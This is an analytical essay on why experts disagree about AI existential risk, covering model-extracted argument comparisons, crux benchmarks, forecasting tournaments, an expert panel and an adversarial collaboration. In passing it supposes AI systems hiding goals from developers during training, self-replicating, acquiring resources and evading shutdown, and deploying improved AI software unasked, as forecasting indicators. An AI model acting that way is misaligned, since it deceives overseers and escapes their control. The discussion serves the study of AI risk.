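| Is AI safety more like improving jet engines or building a perpetual motion machine? | Causal | Derivative |

All four derivative disagreements supposedly depend on the first root, but the two premises that the models oppose there could both be true. LeCun's is that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and Yampolskiy's is that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The models' description of the clash adds that permanent control will be impossible, but that is Yampolskiy's conclusion, not part of his premise. Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still expect a fatal bug some decades later, so settling whether it will be gradual might leave the other four disagreements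 intact.

The second and third roots may be the same. In both, one of LeCun's claims conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks leave no second chance. Whether people could recover from a serious failure therefore looks like a better candidate for a shared crux than the speed of progress.

LeCun and Yampolskiy may also be applying different standards. Someone could believe both that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and that the risk is small enough to manage. The two men clearly disagree about how likely doom is, but these two conclusions don't fully capture that disagreement.

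### What divides optimists from pessimists

The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. There were 9,182 opposed pairs, excluding those in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as real disagreements. They identified 19,499 divergences, including 12,761 roots, or about 1.7 roots for each pair with any divergence.

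Truong and colleagues compared the types of divergence with the types of premise the guests used, to see which kinds of premise people disagree about most. If guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the columns in this table would match.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of all divergences | Share of roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 25% | 26% |
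| Factual | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Evaluative | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Definitional | 5% | 3% | 4% |

They conclude that the two sides disagree mainly about predictions and causal claims, and less about facts or values. They sum up the dispute as "design versus emergence". Optimists see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as a process that can go beyond what people foresee. They reached this summary by interpreting the models' lists of optimistic and pessimistic arguments, not by factor analysis.

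The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the pairs come from 193 conclusions, and a single pessimistic conclusion can appear in up to 87 of them. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs. For causal premises, the gap between their share of roots and their share of premises is 11.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 10.6 to 12.4 points if pairs are treated as independent and 6.4 to 16.9 points if conclusions are resampled, so the gap is still clearly above zero. But some guests contributed several conclusions, which the resampling treated as unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

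The low share of factual divergences may partly result from labelling. Two comparisons about existential risk are printed in full, LeCun with Yampolskiy and the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They contain 11 divergences, eight of which involve at least one factual premise, but the models labelled only three of the eight as factual. For instance, they labelled the dispute about jet engines and perpetual motion as causal, although none of its premises was causal. Two comparisons are too few to show how common this is. Factual premises may also clash less often in reality, because people tend to start an argument from facts they expect others to accept.

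The claim that values matter little has weaker support. Evaluative premises made up about the same share of all divergences as of all premises, and were under-represented only among root divergences. That under-representation depends on how the models separated root from derivative divergences, and DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final decision for only 72.5% of divergences.

Some of the optimistic arguments also involve unusual values. Four guests argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out. Another thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological threat, because AI might keep something interesting happening in the universe. Someone who wants humanity to survive could agree with these guests' forecasts and still be horrified. Truong and colleagues note that an adversarial collaboration between experts also found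 little conflict over values, but its participants may not have included anyone with views like these.

### The debate over AI companions

In the debate over AI and human relationships, by contrast, only 265 of the 1,030 opposed pairs (26%) were real disagreements. In most pairs, one person could hold both conclusions, for example that AI companions comfort isolated people and that they tempt other people away from human partners.

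Causal disputes were the most common type of divergence in this debate, at 41%. Evaluative disputes made up 33% of the divergences but 26% of the premises, and definitional disputes made up 8% of the divergences but 4% of the premises. The sample was small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

One comparison was between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda said that 80% of Replika's conversations make users feel better immediately. Huberman objected to AI personas on dating apps because he considers real human interaction preferable. All three of their disagreements were about values, so better data on users' moods would not settle them. The models can therefore detect value disagreements, which makes it less likely that they missed most of those in the debate about existential risk.

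### What people checked

Two doctoral students tested how well the models extracted premises. They first extracted conclusions and chains from 30 summaries themselves, then judged the models' versions. In the first round, at least one student had reservations about 11 of the models' 109 chains. After Truong and colleagues updated the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found any invented content.

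This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into premises, but models also wrote the summaries, and the students' test did not cover that step. Both rounds also used the same 30 summaries, so the second round doesn't show how well the updated system handles new material.

The updated system extracted nearly twice as many chains from the same summaries. If the numbers of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions both doubled, the number of pairs would quadruple without anyone disagreeing more. The 12,761 roots therefore don't measure how much people disagree, although the shares of each type may be more stable.

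The students did not check the later steps, in which the models classified which premises clash and which clashes are roots. The main evidence for those steps is that the models often agreed. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in 74% of cases and located it in the same premises in 60%. This agreement doesn't show that the models were right, because they can make the same mistake.

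Another problem is that 76% of conclusions rest partly on premises the speaker never stated, and nobody asked the guests whether they held the beliefs that the models added. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such additions. The researchers told five language models a real writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. Among essays with the same main argument, only 18% of a model's supporting reasons were unique, on average, when it wrote on behalf of different people, compared with 41% in the essays people had written. The models also favoured general reasons over concrete cases.

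The problem may be smaller when a model fills a gap in an interview, since that is a narrower task than writing an essay. But the model could still add what a typical person with the guest's conclusion would think instead of what the guest thinks. That would matter especially for cruxes, because people may not state a belief that seems obvious to them, even if their whole argument depends on it.

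### Why a root need not be a crux

Settling a root would not necessarily change anyone's conclusion. LeCun had at least three separate reasons for optimism: developers can add guardrails gradually, good AI systems can counter rogue ones, and countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs. Each reason is one side of a root, but LeCun could abandon any one and still rely on the other two, so none of them is necessarily a crux.

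A direct test would be to show guests their roots and ask what they would conclude if they changed their minds about each one. Their answers would be imperfect evidence of which disagreements depend on which, but better than a model's judgement.

The results also provide little information about alignment researchers. The guests include Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, but one of the pairs on existential risk consists of the film director Alex Garland and the political commentator Tucker Carlson. The study also compares optimists only with pessimists. If the models labelled both Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as pessimists, the study would not compare them, although their disagreement is one of the best known in the field.

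Truong and colleagues treated alignment and control as a separate topic, with 324 conclusions, but did not compare these in pairs. Of the 324, 102 were optimistic and 164 pessimistic, so matching each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one would give more than 16,000 pairs. The code is public, so someone else could run this comparison, which would be more relevant to alignment difficulty than the one on existential risk.

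The long period covered also complicates comparisons, because later guests had seen newer systems. One pair consists of the chip designer Jim Keller (episode 70) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (episode 475), who appeared more than five years later.

### Can models identify cruxes?

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the cruxes in their own forecasts. A model can forecast the same event many times without remembering its earlier answers. The paper defines a crux as a sub-question on which these forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. Unlike a person's crux, which belongs to one set of beliefs, a crux in this sense is a property of many forecasts.

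The data came from 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The models made nine forecasts of each game from a fixed set of scouting reports. They made about 30 forecasts of each Metaculus event, with separate web searches for each one. Reber and colleagues then compared three ways of finding cruxes:

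- asking a model to predict them in advance
- extracting them from one finished forecast
- comparing many finished forecasts in pairs and recording where they disagreed.

They treated the third method as the standard. To score the predicted cruxes, they took up to 25 from each list, mixed them, and used another model to group those that meant the same thing. The overlap score was the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists.

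The score depends on the sizes of the groups, so it was compared with a baseline computed by randomly shuffling the labels that show which list each crux came from. Suppose each list has two cruxes, and the four form two groups of two. If each group contains cruxes from only one list, the overlap is zero. After shuffling, there is a two-in-three chance that both groups are mixed, so the baseline is 67%.

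| Source of the cruxes | Basketball overlap | Basketball baseline | Metaculus overlap | Metaculus baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted in advance | 13% | 39% | 40% | 71% |
| Extracted from one forecast | 19% | 25% | 49% | 44% |

Predicted cruxes scored below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events. The baseline is the average score that two random samples from the same pool of cruxes would get, so a lower score means that the predicted and discovered cruxes tended to be about different things, not that the models did worse than guessing. Cruxes from a single forecast scored much closer to the baseline.

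Part of the difference was that the discovered cruxes were more specific. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one discovered crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking the model for more specific predictions narrowed the basketball gap from 25 points to 16.

The turnover example also shows a weakness in the standard. A disagreement about one statistic from an earlier game may hardly affect the forecast, but it counts as much as one about which team is better. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight the cruxes by importance or check the grouping against human judgements. Most of the forecasts also came from small models, and the model that predicted the Metaculus cruxes never saw the web searches. The results show that the two lists differ, but not that the predicted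 cruxes were unimportant.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether a crux would change the conclusion. It tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, a model proposed a smaller question that events would answer within about a month. The model's score depended on how far the market's probability for the main question moved when the answer became known. Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 57%. Choosing a moment at random scored 0.007, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 55%. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved on this. P(doom) has no comparable market, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

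These results suggest that a model's guess about what a podcast guest's conclusion depends on is too unreliable to use without asking the guest. They give more support to extracting each guest's argument separately before comparing it with others, as Truong and colleagues did. Reber and colleagues got similar results whether they extracted cruxes from each forecast separately and then pooled them, or compared forecasts directly. For basketball, the overlap was 28%, against a baseline of 31%.

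A single interview may still miss much of what a person's opinion depends on. In the basketball data, the cruxes from one forecast covered only 29% of the discovered cruxes, compared with 38% for a random selection of the same size. People's reasoning may vary similarly. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, varied with his mood. The podcast data could help test this, because 40 of the existential-risk pairs that Truong and colleagues excluded contained an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion from the same person.

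## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities, as they do in a survey, but the organisers later check them against events and reward accuracy. In principle, this could show which side of the AI debate understands the subject better. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks in 2022. Since 2025, it has also run a panel of experts who answer new questions every month.

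### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Organisers had advertised it in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* as having questions about the next three years, the next ten, and 30 or more years ahead.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The long-range questions would not resolve until 2100, so participants also predicted each other's answers.

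Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities for 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts divided by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Neither definition covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, so someone's P(doom) could be higher than the probability they gave for either outcome.

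Experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen. Dividing the second row by the first gives the implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, which is 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. On the log scale, as with Carlsmith's reviewers, the probability of catastrophe accounts for 84% of the gap in extinction forecasts. This calculation is rough because the ratio of two medians may differ from the typical participant's ratio.

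Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no event will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme answers about the long run but not about the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

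The first observation can also be explained without bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts for the next few years. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, because the organisers could compare them with real answers. They also contrast with Bourget and Chalmers' results, in which philosophers slightly underestimated how many colleagues shared their views.

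### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers knowledge of 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

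| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts divided by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **2.5** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The ratios in the last column show how strongly each result favours the experts' expectations. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, someone who had found the two groups equally credible about AI progress would now favour the experts by roughly 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would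 give about 65 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple prediction of no change. Superforecasters did better on some questions about green technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. A general habit of expecting slow change would make forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI. Superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk may therefore reflect this habit as well as their beliefs about AI.

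Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought existential catastrophes were. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the accuracy scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. It would be more useful to know whether people who did well on the AI questions were more worried about AI. The experts did better on those questions than the superforecasters and were more worried, but the two groups also differed in other ways, including how much they knew about AI.

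AI has since gone far beyond the four results in the table. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year.

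Some forecasts have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from another survey with the results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, which may have helped.

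Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So far, there is clearer evidence that people underestimated AI's capabilities than that they underestimated its economic effects. If the dispute over P(doom) is mainly about what happens once AI systems are highly capable, errors in forecasting benchmarks do little to settle it.

### A panel that answers every month

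The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in summer 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time. Panelists predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers of those who took part both times.

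| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, in nine months. In 2022, four months of argument had barely moved either side on existential risk. Seeing new AI systems may change people's minds more than arguments do. However, the panel's question was about AI's importance rather than its danger, and people can agree that AI will be as important as electricity while disagreeing about existential risk.

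The two groups also have similar timelines. The institute asked when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The two questions differ, so comparing the answers gives only weak evidence that timelines have converged, but timelines no longer seem to be a good candidate for a shared crux.

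Superforecasters even expected faster progress than experts on one measure, the length of software task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Both groups seem to have been too cautious about 2026. They expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but by the time the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

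### How much speed could explain

The next monthly survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. Panelists estimated the probability of such a catastrophe under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

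| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Whether progress is rapid therefore looks like a crux for many experts. But it can't easily explain a gap as large as the one in the 2022 tournament. Suppose two people accept the median expert's figures for 2100 and ignore speeds in between. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 60%. Their estimates of catastrophe are

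$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$$

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 6.8\%$$

The second is less than twice the first, whereas the experts' median in 2022 was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Even if two people were completely certain of opposite speeds, their estimates would differ only by a factor of five. People who disagree by more than that must also disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

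These conditional forecasts also don't show how much danger speed itself would cause. In Alexander's example, a forecaster may expect a worse economy if the Democrats win an election simply because a weak economy helps them win. Similarly, rapid AI progress might coincide with fiercer competition between companies, which could account for some of the extra risk.

It is also hard to say how likely panelists think rapid progress is. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. The institute initially reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum user titotal explains why that was wrong, and the institute corrected its report. An expert certain of moderate progress might still answer 23% because they expect some colleagues to judge it differently.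 Asking panelists to predict each other's answers makes otherwise unscorable questions scorable, but it measures how they expect the panel to judge events rather than how likely they think each scenario is.

Later in the summer, the institute asked about the benefits of AI. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. Experts as a group thus associate rapid progress with both longer lives and a higher risk of catastrophe, so a single scale from optimist to pessimist would misrepresent their views.

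### Disagreement, doubt and changes of mind

Some of what looks like disagreement in the panel is each person's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that differences between experts account for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's forecasts accounts for the rest. For example, suppose Ruth's forecast for a milestone centres on 2035 and Omar's on 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each centre is five years from their mean of 2040, so the variance between the centres is 5² = 25. The variance within each forecast is also 25, so each source accounts for half of the total. If the milestone arrived in 2040, it would be only one standard deviation from both centres, and neither Ruth nor Omar would have much reason to change their mind.

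Asking the same people repeatedly has an advantage over AI Impacts' surveys, whose participants change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that it may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Repeated surveys could also test possible cruxes. If panelists who came to expect AGI sooner also raised their estimates of catastrophe, and other panelists did not, that would be better evidence that expecting AGI sooner makes people more worried about catastrophe than a correlation from a single survey. A shared cause, such as an alarming incident, could still have changed both beliefs.

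To run this test, the institute needs to repeat questions about both beliefs, and enough people need to change their minds. Between the two surveys about AI's importance, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. If these shares apply to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, only about 70 moved that far, some probably by chance. If chance accounted for half of the variation in each measured change, a true correlation of 0.6 between two changes would appear as 0.3. The institute could estimate this chance variation by asking some panelists the same question twice within a week or two.

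The institute also plans to look for "schools of thought" in the panel. This would be more informative than comparing experts with superforecasters, because those groups were defined by credentials rather than beliefs.

### When both sides expect the same near future

Tournaments and panels improve on ordinary surveys by making some answers checkable and giving people a reason to be careful. They also collect written reasons, which can reveal disagreements that the probabilities do not show. But scoring cannot distinguish between people who make the same near-term forecasts.

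The reason follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose an onlooker is unsure whether Ruth's or Omar's view of AI is right. After some event, the odds in favour of Omar's view should be

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability Omar gave the event}}{\text{probability Ruth gave the event}}$$

If both gave the event a 70% chance, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Ruth and Omar both put 90% on superintelligence this century and could easily agree about every benchmark until 2030. They disagree about whether developers will fail to align superintelligence and how bad a failure would be. The 2022 tournament had this problem because the strongest believers in AI risk did not stand out in their short-range forecasts.

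Someone who wants to settle the dispute by forecasting can reply that the near-term questions were badly chosen, since people who agree about benchmarks may still disagree about early signs of danger. One question might be whether an outside audit before 2030 will find that a leading AI system had hidden a goal from its developers throughout training. If Omar says 60% and Ruth says 20%, such a finding would triple the odds in favour of Omar's view. If audits found no such case by then, those odds would halve.

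In their written reasons, some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity, and others were less confident. Much of the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers was over a similar question, how societies respond to failures. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute could combine these subjects in another indicator by asking how likely governments are to impose restrictions within a year of an event that harmful.

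The wording would need care. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as a restriction on initial release, because the models were already available, but it still seems relevant to whether governments will act.

To find better indicators, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions whose answers would substantially change people's views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability of extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. This result is encouraging, but it rests on eight people's predictions of how they would react, and the new questions may still not be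 very informative. In the institute's follow-up study of why participants disagreed, the best near-term question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

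## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) proposed that rival schools of thought use such projects to negotiate bets on divisive issues, with their reputations at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the two sides together. Participants predicted how particular events would change their own estimates, rather than placing bets. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk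 debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The institute picked people who disagreed. All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The institute expected them all to give estimates above 10%, but two gave 9% and 4%.

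Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Everyone argued on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks, usually with a moderator.

The participants estimated the probability that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the human population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

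| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Few of these changes came from the other side's arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said the reason was regulation or growing public and political attention to AI risk. One sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher.

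This lack of movement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects and found that the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem rather than a winner. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics barely changing their estimates. One argued that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, it is probably weak. Another objected that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. The first replied that superforecasters in the original tournament, who weren't chosen for scepticism, had hardly changed their estimates either. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics thought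 the result was still informative, because deeper engagement could have raised the group's estimates by a few points but didn't.

The objection about selection seems right for this project. The project shows that many hours of argument may not persuade people who have already rejected a conclusion, but it does not show how a typical superforecaster would react. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and several of the concerned participants also had strong short-range records.

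### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The camps had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
- They had different expectations about events before 2030.
- They had different expectations about the longer run.
- They had different worldviews that go beyond AI.

To test the first, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two camps gave similar lists. Both included, for instance, the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that alignment is an unsolved technical problem.

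One reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned camp's arguments left out the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This matters because the sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while some concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps to survival. Carlsmith and Soares had argued over which steps to multiply. However, the report quotes only one concerned participant who made the claim about survival in the final survey, so the sceptics may have left it out because they rarely heard it.

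The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, since someone can list an argument without understanding why others find it convincing.

### Scoring a crux with conditional forecasts

To test whether the camps disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, the institute needed a way to score possible cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each and four that took them about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event in question would occur and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Together with their overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe, these determine the probability of catastrophe if the event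 doesn't occur.

For example, suppose a concerned person and a sceptic give these answers:

| Probability | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, as things stand | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| The indicator occurs | 50% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe if it occurs | 32% | 4% | 28 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 8% | about 0.7% | about 7 |

The last row can be calculated from the others. The sceptic gives the indicator a 10% chance of occurring and puts the risk at 4% if it does, which contributes 10% × 4% = 0.4 percentage points to the overall 1%. The other 0.6 points must come from the 90% chance that the indicator doesn't occur, so the risk in that case is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.7%.

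The report's first measure, "value of information", is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It uses a standard formula for how far apart two probabilities *p* and *q* are:

$$D(p, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If *c* is the probability of the indicator, *u* is the current estimate of catastrophe, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the estimates with and without the indicator, the value of information is

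$$c\,D(u_1, u) + (1-c)\,D(u_0, u)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with the most informative answer possible, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the indicator is worth 9.5% of that maximum to the concerned person and 5.6% to the sceptic.

The second measure, "value of discrimination", is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. Here they disagree about how likely the indicator is, so the researchers combine their odds. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 have a geometric mean of 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then

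$$0.25 \times 28 + 0.75 \times 7.3 = 12.5 \text{ points}$$

This is 34% smaller than the current 19 points. The report measures gaps as *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*), where *a* and *b* are the two people's estimates, and by that measure the expected reduction is 49%.

Each person expects the other's estimate to move on average and their own to stay the same, which the compromise over the odds obscures. If the indicator has a 50% chance, as the concerned person believes, that person's estimate will average 20% (half of 32% plus half of 8%) and the sceptic's will rise to an average of 2.3%. If the sceptic's odds are right, the sceptic's estimate will stay at 1% on average and the concerned person's will fall to an average of 10.4%. The expected gap is therefore 17.7 percentage points in the first case and 9.4 in the second.

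### The strongest near-term cruxes

Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For each of eight indicators, the table shows each camp's median probability and the expected change in the gap for the median pair, on the report's scale.

| Indicator, by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected change in gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
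| An AI-controlled robot can assemble a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | −2.1% |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | −1.6% |
| The computation needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | −1.4% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | +1.6% |
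| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | +7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version. But either answer would leave the camps far apart. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to about 23% if METR finds no such abilities, and the median sceptic's would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if it does find them.

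The report illustrates the 5% with a pair it calls Blake and Yael.

| Probability | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, as things stand | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| METR finds the abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% |

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the answer should narrow this pair's gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. They seem to have taken the percentage reduction from their logarithmic scale and applied it to a gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, a reduction of 1 point, or 4.6%. Almost all of this reduction comes from Blake's lower odds that METR will find the abilities. The expected gap shrinks by 1.8 points using Blake's odds and hardly changes using Yael's.

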